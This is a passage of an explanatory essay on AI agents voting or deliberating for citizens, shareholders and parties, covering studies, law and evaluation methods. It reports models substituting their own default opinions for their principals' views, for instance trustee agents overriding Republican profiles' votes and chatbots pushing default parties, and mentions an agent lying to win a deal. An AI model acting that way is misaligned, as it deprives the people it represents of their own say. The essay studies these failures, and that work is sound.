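In an invented example, a limit on carbon emissions scores 40 for a voter in the first period and 70 in each of the next five, while having no limit scores 60 in all six. With the discount factor α at 1, the limit wins by 390 to 360. With α at 0.5, having no limit wins by about 118 to 108. The result changes because the designer set α differently, even though the voter's values and circumstances are the same.

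On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation, trustee votes that gave weight to the long term generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% in the delegate condition to nearly 100%. On contested questions, the same method moved votes towards the opinion the model gave when asked for its own. Agreement between GPT-4o's votes and its own opinion rose from 63% to 83%. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

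The shift was much larger for the Republican profiles, whose agreement with the models' defaults on contested questions rose from 19% to nearly 62%. Among the Democratic profiles, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. A trustee agent of this kind would have voted roughly as most Democrats wanted, but would have replaced many Republicans' preferred votes with the model's defaults.

These voters were fictional, so the experiment can't show whether real people would endorse the trustee's choices. The models are now old, but the gap tended to be wider in the larger ones, so there is no reason to assume that newer models have closed it. Fulay and colleagues also use the word "delegate" loosely, since their delegate guesses a vote that the principal never instructed it to cast.

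The results support letting an agent use its own judgment about how to achieve a person's goals, but not about what those goals should be. Ruth's agent may judge whether a fare increase would pay for night buses, but Ruth decides whether night buses are worth the money.

### Twins that vote first

The economists Hans Gersbach, of ETH Zurich, and César Martinelli have proposed a referendum in which AI agents vote first and citizens make the final decision. When Swissinfo described the scheme in *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond*, the two had outlined it in a bulletin of Gersbach's institute but not yet in a scientific paper. Every citizen gets an agent, called a Digital Twin Citizen, which learns their political views and ethical values over time. After the twins vote, officials publish the non-binding result and the public debates it. Citizens then vote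 themselves, and can change their twin's preliminary choice.

Martinelli told Swissinfo that the scheme could save local democracy, because the media concentrate on national issues and people often vote on local ones without knowing much about them. He calls the first round the "counterpart of an informed survey". The final vote lets people take into account their emotions and any facts the twins missed.

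The scheme's effect depends on how it treats citizens who don't vote in the second round. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, whose twins vote 560 to 440 for a proposal. After the debate, 400 people vote in person, 180 for and 220 against. If only their votes count, the proposal fails. If the twins' choices stand for the 600 who stayed at home, and those twins split in the same proportion as all 1,000, they add 336 votes for and 264 against, and the proposal passes by 516 to 484. The twins only recommend under the first rule, but under the second they decide for anyone who doesn't override them, and in this example they reverse the result of the in-person vote. Only the first rule fits Martinelli's insistence that humans make the final decisions.

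A public first round can give voters useful information. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025) compares one round of voting with two, in theory and in simulations where language-model voters each received a private clue about which option was better. In the two-round version, everyone saw the first result before voting again, which led to the right outcome more often in some conditions. The benefit comes from combining different voters' clues. Twins that run on the same model and read the same news have fewer separate clues to combine, so the published result may look like the judgment of a whole town when it is closer to the opinion of one well-informed adviser.

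Martinelli's replies to other worries are mixed. He says that the twins would use the same sources as their owners, and that developers could train them to spot misleading content. But someone then has to decide what counts as misleading, and a twin that filters its owner's sources is no longer using the same ones. He also says that electoral authorities could run and monitor the twins as a service, like vote counting. But two developers who model the same citizen may in good faith produce different votes, while two people who count the same ballots should get the same number.

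Another of Gersbach's proposals, Assessment Voting, achieves much of this without twins. A random but representative group of citizens votes first, officials publish the result, and a debate follows before the full vote. Because the first voters are people who can explain their votes, Assessment Voting is the obvious comparison for any trial of the twins.

The idea has since become more modest. Gersbach now leads a research project running from 2026 to 2031. NOMIS Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy* describes the project's tools as digital personal voting advisors. His team will study a version of "voting twice" in which the AI gives a non-binding recommendation and the citizen then casts the final vote, which puts the project at the second step on the scale above. The team plans controlled experiments and, where possible, pilots in Swiss referendums.

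### Shareholders and token holders

Schneier and Sanders expect AI proxies to appear outside government first, and shareholder votes are the most likely place. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing what these investors want. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but in a pilot at Vanguard, one of the largest fund companies, only 2% of eligible investors signed up. Each policy also bundles positions on different issues, much like a party programme.

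Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose an agent for each investor instead. It could learn that someone supports climate measures in general but makes an exception for the industry she works in. For each proposal, the model estimates the probability that the investor would approve. The fund weights each estimate by the size of the investment and adds them up:

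support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

where v is an investor's share of the fund's money and p the probability of approval. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding. It can matter a great deal. Suppose three investors hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of approving at 90%, 45% and 45%. Without rounding, support is 63%. With rounding, only the first investor counts as a yes, and support drops to 40%. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies what has gone missing here: people who fill in a ballot decide for themselves how their opinion becomes a number.

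In this design, the agent tells the investor about each decision and the reasons for it, and she can correct the agent for next time. This puts the agent high on the scale, close to acting alone. Fulay and colleagues also hope that agents will eventually vote as the investor would if she had more time and knowledge, which would turn the agent from a delegate into a trustee. They had not tested any of this in an experiment. They note that researchers could check the agent's predictions against real votes on past proposals, which would make shareholder meetings a good testing ground.

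Blockchain projects have a similar problem with voters' limited attention. Many let the holders of their tokens vote on spending and rules, often through a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which carries out decisions through software. The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, has plans for AI delegates that would vote for token holders. First-hand statements differ on how much the AI would do. In *H-AI-L to the Chief*, the abstract of a conference talk, Rettig (2025) announced work on "an AI President to govern NEAR", so that people could focus on other things. A monthly update on House of Stake, Near's governance system, in which people lock up tokens to gain voting power, describes only an assistant that might help users obtain and delegate voting power, and summarise proposals with recommendations. Neither statement describes an AI delegate that has already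 voted for anybody.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, opposes handing power directly to AI systems. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity*, he argued in a post on X that weak systems could flood governance with poor judgements, and proposed personal agents that support people's own decisions. Under his February 2026 proposal, an agent asks its user when it is unsure how they would vote. Schneier and Sanders make the same suggestion in AI Frontiers, and add that the agent could ask about the issues its user cares about most.

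That addition matters because an agent that is 95% sure of each of 200 votes, and right to be, will still get about 10 wrong without asking about any. Asking about the important ones at least confines the errors to votes that matter less to its principal. An agent that is confidently mistaken has a worse problem, because it never asks. To address this, Schneier and Sanders propose that the agent guess the answer to a new question and check with its owner, who then learns how far to trust it. To catch false confidence, the agent would have to do this on questions it thinks are easy.

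These settings are easier than a public election. Proxy voting is already normal in companies. Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder authorise another person to vote for her, and this authority expires after three years unless the document sets a longer term. Companies also count votes by money invested, so nobody expects each person to have an equal say. Since most small investors don't vote at all, an agent replaces very little participation. On a blockchain, votes are often public and software can enforce the limits of a mandate. However, Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 technical standards written specifically for AI agents on Ethereum were final. Investors and token holders who are dissatisfied can usually sell their shares or tokens.

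Most of this doesn't carry over to the state. A citizen can't sell her stake in a country, and the law binds people who never voted for it, including children and many foreign residents. Each citizen is entitled to an equal vote, so an agent that represents some groups less accurately than others denies those groups something they are owed. Ballots in public elections are also secret. A successful trial among shareholders would show that agents can learn people's preferences and that people will correct the agents, but it wouldn't show that a state may count the agents' votes.

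### Who may cast a vote

Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees elections by secret ballot. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, says in General Comment 25 (1996) that voters can't waive their protection against being forced to disclose how they voted. An agent that votes leaves a record of the vote with whoever runs the agent, and an auditor would need the same record.

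Many countries also prohibit voting on someone else's behalf. Under section 14 of Germany's Federal Elections Act, people may vote only once and only personally, and the act expressly rules out voting through a representative. A voter who can't read or has a disability may receive only technical help in expressing a choice she has made herself. Help that replaces or alters her decision is unlawful. By analogy, a German voter's AI agent could do no more than inform her and perhaps recommend how to vote.

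France and the United Kingdom allow proxy voting, but the proxy must be a person who is entitled to vote, and can act for only a few others. Under the French electoral code, a proxy can act for at most two people, and only one of those authorisations can be drawn up in France. The principal can cancel at any time, or vote in person before the proxy does. In UK parliamentary elections, since the Elections Act 2022, a proxy can act for at most four voters, of whom at most two can be ordinary domestic voters. These caps stop one person from collecting many votes. A single language model acting for a million citizens would defeat that purpose, even if each citizen had a separate agent.

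Article 27 of the French constitution voids binding instructions to members of parliament and makes their right to vote personal, with narrow exceptions for delegating it. Germany's Basic Law likewise frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions. Both constitutions thus reflect Burke's view that representatives should use their own judgment. In both countries, a party's agent can advise the party's legislators, but neither the agent nor the party can lawfully bind their votes.

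The European Union's AI Act regulates the software but not who may vote. Annex III lists as high-risk any AI system intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for campaign logistics, are exempt. A voting adviser built for an election seems clearly covered. A general chatbot is a less clear case, because coverage depends on what its provider intends it for. The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile individuals, which an agent has to do to represent its principal.

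Requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Matching authority to the decision

Where the law leaves a choice, it should depend on whether the decision is reversible, whether it is binding, and whether it is technical or moral. If the decision is reversible, a principal who discovers a mistake can still act on it. If it is advisory rather than binding, someone has a chance to catch the mistake before it is imposed on other people. On a technical question the agent can be right or wrong about the facts, but on a moral question it may have only its principal's values, or its own defaults, to go on.

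The table gives the most authority that seems defensible for each kind of decision, and a principal can always grant less. Even when a moral question is only advisory, the principal still needs to confirm the agent's statement, because people will take it as the principal's own conviction.

| Kind of decision | Example | Highest defensible authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory, technical | Comments on a draft bus timetable | Acts alone, with a log |
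| Advisory, moral | A statement to a public consultation on assisted dying | Acts after confirmation |
| Binding, reversible, technical | A shareholder vote to reappoint an auditor | Acts unless vetoed, and asks when unsure |
| Binding, reversible, moral | A shareholder vote on a company's political donations | Acts after confirmation |
| Binding, irreversible, technical | A payment from a blockchain project's common funds | Acts after confirmation |
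| Binding, irreversible, moral | A charity's vote to dissolve itself | Recommends; the principal votes |
| Any public election or binding referendum | The vote on Ruth's bus fares | Recommends; the principal votes |

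## How an agent learns what a citizen or a party wants

Once Ruth has decided what her agent may do, the agent needs to know what she wants. Developers can give it her age, education and politics, a record of her choices, an interview with her, or access to her messages and browsing history. They can also have it keep notes on her over the years. The language model fills any remaining gaps with what it learned in training.

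### Demographic profiles

The simplest method is to describe the citizen in the agent's instructions, for example as "a 52-year-old woman with a degree who lives in a city and leans left". From this the agent can infer what people with those traits tend to think. If six in ten of them support night buses, the agent's best guess is yes for all ten, and it is wrong about the four who don't.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that a profile of a person does little to help a model predict their answers. In a revised version of the study, they had Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, imitate each of 1,052 American adults on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and living conditions. Given only demographics, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers. Choosing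 the most common answer to each question for everyone would have matched 59.3%. A short paragraph in which people described themselves worked no better than the demographics.

A demographic profile also makes people's attitudes too predictable from their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among the participants and 0.57 among the simulations built from demographics, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If Ruth leans left but dislikes the council's plan for cycle lanes, this kind of agent will probably support the lanes anyway.

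This method intrudes less on Ruth's privacy than the others do, but even a short profile may include her politics and religion. EU data protection law puts both in a special category of data that organisations may use only on limited grounds, such as her explicit consent.

### Past choices and the Brazilian study

A record of choices shows what someone would give up. Ruth may want both night buses and lower fares, and a choice between them shows which matters more to her. In the Brazilian study by Gudino and colleagues, 267 volunteers used a website called Brazucracia to make 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state companies. The 67 proposals form 2,211 possible pairs, and each volunteer judged about 33 on average.

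The researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on the choices of half the participants. Each example combined a person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation with the proposal the person chose. They showed every pair of proposals in both orders, because language models sometimes prefer an option for its position in the text. They then gave the models the other participants' profiles and compared the models' predictions with those people's real choices.

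The best model, Llama-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B each got about 70% right, and a much simpler language model did no better than chance.

However, the models had been given none of the choices made by the people they were tested on. They had learned how people with various profiles choose, and applied that to new profiles. The 76.7% therefore doesn't measure how well an agent would do if it had Ruth's own record. The researchers also tried adding some of a participant's own choices to the profile. This improved the estimates of what the whole group wanted, but they didn't measure the improvement for each person.

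They compared the models with the bundle rule, which predicts that left-wing voters will choose Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. In his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero reports results for six models and four combinations of voter and programme, and the models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. In all three exceptions, left-wing voters chose one of Bolsonaro's proposals, the sort of departure from the party line that an agent ought to catch. The rule cannot predict a choice between two proposals from the same programme, and in those cases the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

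All the models predicted conservatives and centrists less accurately than left-wing volunteers, and people without a degree less accurately than graduates. Most volunteers were left-wing, so the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, but the gaps remained. Recruiting more conservatives would probably not have closed them. The cause may be the models' original training text, or conservatives' choices may be harder to predict from a profile.

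The results were more impressive for groups. Gudino and colleagues scored each proposal by its win rate:

win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair

They then checked how closely the win rates from a small sample matched those from all 267 participants. A random 5% sample, or about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. This rose to about 75% when they added choices for about 50 more people, predicted by a model trained on the original 13. With a 25% sample, adding predicted choices raised the share explained by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

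Such a model could make a small consultation more informative. But mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a model can estimate the group's views well and still be a poor agent for Ruth. The 267 volunteers also aren't representative of Brazilians.

The order of the options can change the choice of any agent that picks from a list. Depending on the model, the prediction sometimes changed when the same two proposals swapped places, and in some tests it stayed the same less than 70% of the time. A designer can ask the agent each question with the options in both orders and refer the question to the principal if the answers differ.

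Thirty-odd choices between policies can reveal a person's politics about as clearly as their ballot paper would. Fine-tuning a model on those choices adds another privacy problem, because it leaves traces of them in the model that are much harder to delete than a line in a file.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer studies also give the model far more information about each person.

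### Interviews and surveys

An interview can capture reasons, experiences and exceptions that no list of choices contains. Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer that spoke with each participant for about two hours. It asked set questions on topics ranging from the person's life story to their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They also filled in surveys, and answered the test questions again two weeks later.

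The researchers put the transcript, the survey answers or both into the model's instructions. To make the test fair, they hid the survey answers that the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that resembled the interviewer's questions.

| What the prediction used | Share of a person's answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
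| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people changed their answers to about one question in five after two weeks. A simulation that matched every first answer would be more consistent than the people themselves. With both sources, the model's accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

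The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This kind of inference is riskier in politics. If an agent hears that Ruth drives to work and concludes that she opposes spending on buses, it is still stereotyping her, even though it has better information about her.

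Interviews worked better for questions about background, work, religion and class, while surveys worked better for questions about attitudes. A political agent should probably use both, first asking direct questions about the policies and then discussing why the person holds those views and what would change them.

Neither the interview nor the surveys helped the model predict what people did in games where they divided real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with both and 0.27 with demographics alone. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to how they would negotiate, so an agent that bargains needs more direct instructions about which concessions are acceptable.

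The richer information reduced some of the inequality seen in Brazil. With demographics alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best and worst predicted ideological groups. With both sources it differed by 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently those groups answered. The interview alone didn't reliably narrow this gap. The gap between education groups fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points. However, only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, so the study is weakest for the people most likely to be misrepresented.

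A two-hour life story is sensitive. Participants discussed their families, and the questions covered arrests of relatives and friends. The researchers have not released the interviews, and participants' consent allows only academic use. A company running Ruth's agent could not restrict access to her transcript as tightly, because the agent would need to consult it.

The agent may need much less than the full transcript. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy was 68.7%. A developer could therefore let Ruth check a summary, then keep the summary and delete the recording. These results don't show that a 24-minute interview would be enough, because a random fifth of a long conversation still touches on many subjects.

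Several of the researchers now own stakes in companies that sell simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A larger series of tests gave much weaker results. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and Peng, 2025), 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used the answers to build digital twins of these people, invited the people back for 19 new studies, and gave the twins the same tasks. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

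The twins of people who answered higher than others tended only weakly to answer higher too, with an average correlation of 0.20 across all outcomes. The correlation was 0.15 for twins given only demographics and 0.08 for a model given no information about the person.

Peng and colleagues also scored the twins by how close their answers were to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. If Ruth answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and her twin answers 3, the twin scores 75%. The full twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 74.6% using demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers scored 62.9%, only 11.9 percentage points below the full twins.

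An agent that votes has to do well on both measures. Suppose Ruth and her brother rate a fare increase at 2 and 3 out of 7, and both would vote against it. If their AI twins rate it at 5 and 6, the twins rank the siblings in the right order but vote for an increase that both siblings oppose.

The correlations were lower on political questions, and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers showed more support than their human counterparts' for paying taxes for healthcare and for government regulation of fees, and less concern about employers using algorithms to hire. The twins also often correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. A political agent's vote may therefore reflect facts its principal has never heard of, which would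 shift the agent from delegate to trustee without anyone having asked for the change.

The two sets of results may differ partly because the studies tested different things. Park and colleagues tested general attitudes and circumstances, which a long interview about someone's life is likely to touch on. Peng and colleagues often tested situations far from anything in the original questions. They used an older model, GPT-4.1, for their main results, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help, so a better model may not be enough.

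Some of the contrast comes from the choice of score. An earlier version of the interview study reported 85% because the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the consistency of people's own answers. By the same calculation, giving everybody the most common answer would score about 75% in the new version.

Ruth's agent is closer to the situation in the first study if she has talked to it about transport, and closer to the second if it has to infer her view on night buses from a personality test. A short interview about the decision at hand will probably teach it more than another hour of general questions.

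### Personal archives and continuing memory

A personal archive consists of records someone has already left behind, such as emails, posts, documents and browsing history. It can capture behaviour that people forget or prefer not to mention. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of behaviour where interviews fail, as in the money games. They point to earlier work in which a model predicted people's later behaviour from records of their everyday computer use. But a model that can predict which program Ruth will open next may not be able to predict what she thinks of a tax.

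Archives are also very unequal. Gudiño-Rosero mentions a digital twin of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman that was trained on material including many of his own books. Ruth's archive is mostly work messages and plans to meet friends. An agent can easily misread it, because people read articles they disagree with, make jokes and write tactfully to their employers.

This method intrudes most on privacy. Ruth's inbox contains information about her health and finances, and messages from hundreds of people who never agreed to help train her agent. If she wants to use an archive, she would do better to select a few documents, such as a letter she wrote to her councillor, than to give the agent access to everything.

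Continuing memory, the record the agent builds up as it works for Ruth, is the only one of these sources designed to follow changes in her views. The twins in both American studies captured people's views at one point in time and could not learn from their mistakes. There is much less evidence for memory than for interviews, but some of the ways it can fail are predictable.

The agent may save a guess as a fact. Suppose it infers from Ruth's support for cycle lanes that she wants fewer cars, and writes this in its notes. A year later it finds the note, treats it as something she said, and supports a congestion charge on her behalf. Each later decision then seems to confirm the first guess. A designer can prevent this by having the agent mark every entry as stated, confirmed or inferred, and never use an inferred entry as evidence for another inference.

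Entries can also become outdated. Hidalgo's idea of an expiry date would make the agent ask again about views it recorded years ago. But the agent shouldn't replace an entry each time Ruth gives a different answer, because the two-week retest shows that many answers vary without any obvious change of mind. It could show her both answers and ask which one she stands by.

An agent's memory depends on users correcting it, which Habermolt's users seldom did. The memory also becomes more sensitive as it improves. After ten years it would hold a detailed history of Ruth's political opinions, including the ones she has abandoned, and a campaign, an employer or a hostile government would want that history. Storing it on her own device protects it only partly if the agent sends extracts to a model that runs on a company's computers.

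### Parties whose members disagree

Members of a party disagree, so the position its leader states is usually a compromise. An agent given only the compromise has no information about which members dislike it or what they would accept instead. Gudiño-Rosero tried to preserve this disagreement by building party twins from the records of 138 Swiss lawmakers in six parties. The records were votes, speeches and party documents from December 2003 to December 2023.

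A language model turned each lawmaker's record on a topic into a knowledge graph, a network whose points are documents, policies, votes and the groups of people a policy affects, and whose lines are the relations between them. If a lawmaker voted against a higher pension age and spoke about part-time workers, for example, the graph links the policy to the bill, to her vote against it, and to part-time workers. The software merged two policies with similar names only if the lawmaker took the same position on both and they affected the same groups. Anyone who doubts a claim by a lawmaker's agent can follow the links back to the speech or vote behind it.

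Each lawmaker then got an agent that could search these graphs. For 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the agents wrote statements of their positions. Another model acted as mediator and drafted four short party statements, and the agents commented on what the drafts left out or distorted. The mediator then revised the highest-rated draft, and the process ran for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero fixed each agent's support or opposition to match the lawmaker's recorded vote on the project, so the study tests how well the agents explain and combine positions, but not whether they can predict them.

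To measure the result, he divided each party into factions of lawmakers who tended to vote alike. The statement covered a faction if that faction's agents gave it an average of at least 3.75 out of 5 for representing their views. He then compared it with the party's official press release on the same project:

coverage = factions covered ÷ all factions

coverage gap = coverage of the agents' statement − coverage of the press release

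Each faction counts equally, whatever its size. If a party has four factions, and the agents' statement covers three and the press release covers two, the gap is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

The table shows how often the agents' statement covered clearly more factions than the press release. The third column repeats the comparison using ratings that a model made directly from lawmakers' speeches about the projects, without the graphs. The last column shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases.

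| Party | Agents' statement covered more | Same, rated from speeches | Correlation between the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SP) | 10 of 12 projects | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre (Die Mitte) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Liberals (FDP) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP) | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party (EVP) | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

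The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Their mediator had five rounds of feedback from the same agents that later judged the result, while the party's press office had none. Press releases are also supposed to persuade voters and project unity, so a party may leave out a minority's concerns on purpose. No lawmakers rated the texts, so a high score shows that the simulated factions found their views represented, but the real factions might disagree.

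The correlations give reason to doubt that they would. Die Mitte's agents preferred their own statement on nine projects out of ten, yet their ratings of the press releases correlated only weakly with the ratings based on what the lawmakers said. The correlation was slightly weaker for the SVP's agents. The Liberals' advantage disappeared on most projects when the ratings came from speeches, so their result depends heavily on the method.

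As in Brazil, the technology worked better for the left than for conservatives. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservatives may hold a wider range of views. He also suggests that right-wing speakers may more often describe how things are, while left-wing speakers more often say what they want done, which is easier to classify as support or opposition. He doesn't rule out bias in the models' training data. If all parties used this system, some would have worse agents than others.

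High coverage can also hide the disagreement that the method was meant to preserve. On a proposal for a climate fund, Die Mitte's press release and the agents' statement both opposed the plan because of its cost. The agents added concerns about pressure on the cantons and centralisation, but presented them as a single view, so a reader can't tell who holds them or how strongly. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that a party twin should state the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its lawmakers differ. A negotiator would find such a list more useful than a single combined statement, though the party might not want its opponents to see it.

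A party's ordinary members, local councillors and voters may disagree with all of its lawmakers, so a party that wants an agent must decide whose records to use and who may approve the agent's statements. A twin built from old records will also have little basis for responding to a crisis unlike anything in them.

The privacy risk looks low, since the records are public and Gudiño-Rosero used no social media. He warns that digital twins of individual politicians could help people manipulate those politicians, and gives this as a reason for building twins of parties. But his party twin is made of agents for individual lawmakers, so whoever runs it can test which argument would win over each lawmaker.

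### When the model's defaults take over

An agent may have the right information about the citizen or party it represents and still not use it. In a test by the Dutch data protection authority, four well-known chatbots kept recommending the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA despite having the right information about the user (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025).

According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots recommended the PVV for almost any right-wing preference and GroenLinks-PvdA for almost any left-wing one. The PVV got 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA got 25%. The chatbots seem to have reduced detailed positions to "left" or "right" and then named the most prominent party on that side. De León and colleagues report that the chatbots practically never named the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK,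 even for voters who agreed with one of those parties on everything. Better interviews wouldn't have helped these voters, because the chatbots already had their positions.

According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the authority attributed the faults to the way chatbots operate. It did not accuse anyone of rigging the advice. The problem extends beyond the Netherlands. In University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Danish researchers report that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for.

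The mega-study by Peng and colleagues found a similar tendency in digital twins, whose answers were on average closer to those of the same model with no information about the person than to those of the person they were meant to copy. Park and colleagues got the opposite result when they used both interviews and surveys. Their simulations agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with the uninformed model on 64%. With demographics alone, the figures were 61% and 75%.

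A developer can run the same check before giving an agent any authority. The developer asks Ruth a few dozen policy questions, keeps her answers from the agent, and then asks the agent the same questions twice, once with all its information about her and once with none. The questions where Ruth disagrees with the uninformed model matter most, because they are the only ones where the agent has to depart from its defaults to answer as she would. If the informed agent still usually gives the default answer to those questions, it isn't ready to represent her, however well it does on the rest.

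Where the options are known in advance, the developer can also have ordinary software make the final choice instead of the language model. A conventional voting aid uses a fixed rule to compare people's answers to a list of statements with the parties' positions. An agent could explain the issues to Ruth in conversation and record her position on each statement for her to confirm, and ordinary software could then calculate the match. The model might still misunderstand her, but a voter whose recorded positions all agreed with the CDA's would be matched with the CDA.

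## Testing whether agents represent their principals

Researchers usually score an agent by how often its answers match its principal's. But principals send agents to a discussion because they care about the result, and matching their answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting them a good one. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes judging agents by the outcomes they help to produce. It defines this idea exactly and reports an early test of it.

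### Why matching words is not enough

Suppose a mediator shows Ruth a draft statement in favour of raising bus fares. She would reply, "Fine, but only once the night buses are actually running." Her agent writes, "I support the increase on condition that night services begin first." The two replies share few words, but the mediator would add the same condition to the draft in response to either. The agent would lose marks on a test of wording for a difference in style that affects nobody. Jarrett and colleagues note that testers could ignore style if they could separate it from content, but they seldom can.

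Matching can also be too lenient a test. Suppose the agent does what Ruth would have done 95% of the time, and a discussion takes ten turns. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through all ten turns without one. A mistake also affects later turns. If the agent leaves out Ruth's condition in its first comment, the others have no reason to discuss when the night buses will start, and the draft won't mention it. By the fifth turn, the agent is responding to a conversation that would have gone differently with Ruth in it. Testers will miss this if they score each reply separately, using transcripts of discussions that Ruth herself attended.

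### Outcome equivalence in symbols

A social choice function is a rule for what a group should decide, given what everybody wants. "Choose the option that most people prefer" is one example. In symbols:

h(θ) = ω

Here θ (theta) lists everyone's preferences, and ω (omega) is the decision. Nobody can observe θ directly, so the group needs a mechanism, τ (tau), to reach a decision. At each step, the mechanism takes the current state of the discussion, x, and the participants' actions, u, and produces the next state. In a deliberation, x might be the question and the latest draft, and u might be the participants' comments on that draft.

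Let π* be the principals' real behaviour, meaning how likely they are to take each action in each state. Running the mechanism to the end with this behaviour gives an outcome, f(π*, τ). The mechanism implements the social choice function if this outcome is the one the function specifies.

Now replace some or all of the principals with agents, and call the new behaviour π̃. The agents are clones if they behave exactly as the principals would have done in every situation:

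π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every u and x

Outcome equivalence demands less. Let gᵢ(ω) be the payoff to principal i, a number for how good the decision ω is for her. The agents are equivalent to the principals if

E[gᵢ(f(π̃, τ))] = E[gᵢ(f(π*, τ))] for every principal i

The E means an average over many runs, since neither people nor models respond the same way every time. Perfect clones always pass this test, but other agents can pass it too.

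The result depends on the mechanism. Ruth's agent might do well with a mediator that reads comments, but badly in a negotiation where it reveals the highest fare she would accept. Jarrett and colleagues therefore measure agents by the largest difference in payoffs across a set of mechanisms. A designer who knows which mechanism the agents will use can test them on that one alone, but has to test them again if it changes.

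The definition covers only results, so an agent that won Ruth a good deal by lying about her circumstances would meet it. The designer must check separately that the agent kept to its mandate.

### Replacing people's critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine, the mediator that revises its draft statements in response to participants' critiques. The data covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people considered a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million.

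The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to write a given participant's critique. Each model received the question, the participant's own opinion on it, the draft, and what the participant had written in other discussions. In tests with the smaller model, this writing from other discussions was much more useful for predicting a person's critique than demographics or agreement scores from other questions. The researchers tested the models on 462 people whose writing was not in the training data.

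The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or the whole group's with the models' versions, and had the mediator revise the draft again. Another model estimated how far each participant would agree with the new statement. Critiques from models without fine-tuning clearly lowered the estimated agreement. Critiques from the fine-tuned models lowered it little or not at all, even when they replaced the whole group's.

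In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger model also agreed, but included the participant's warning.

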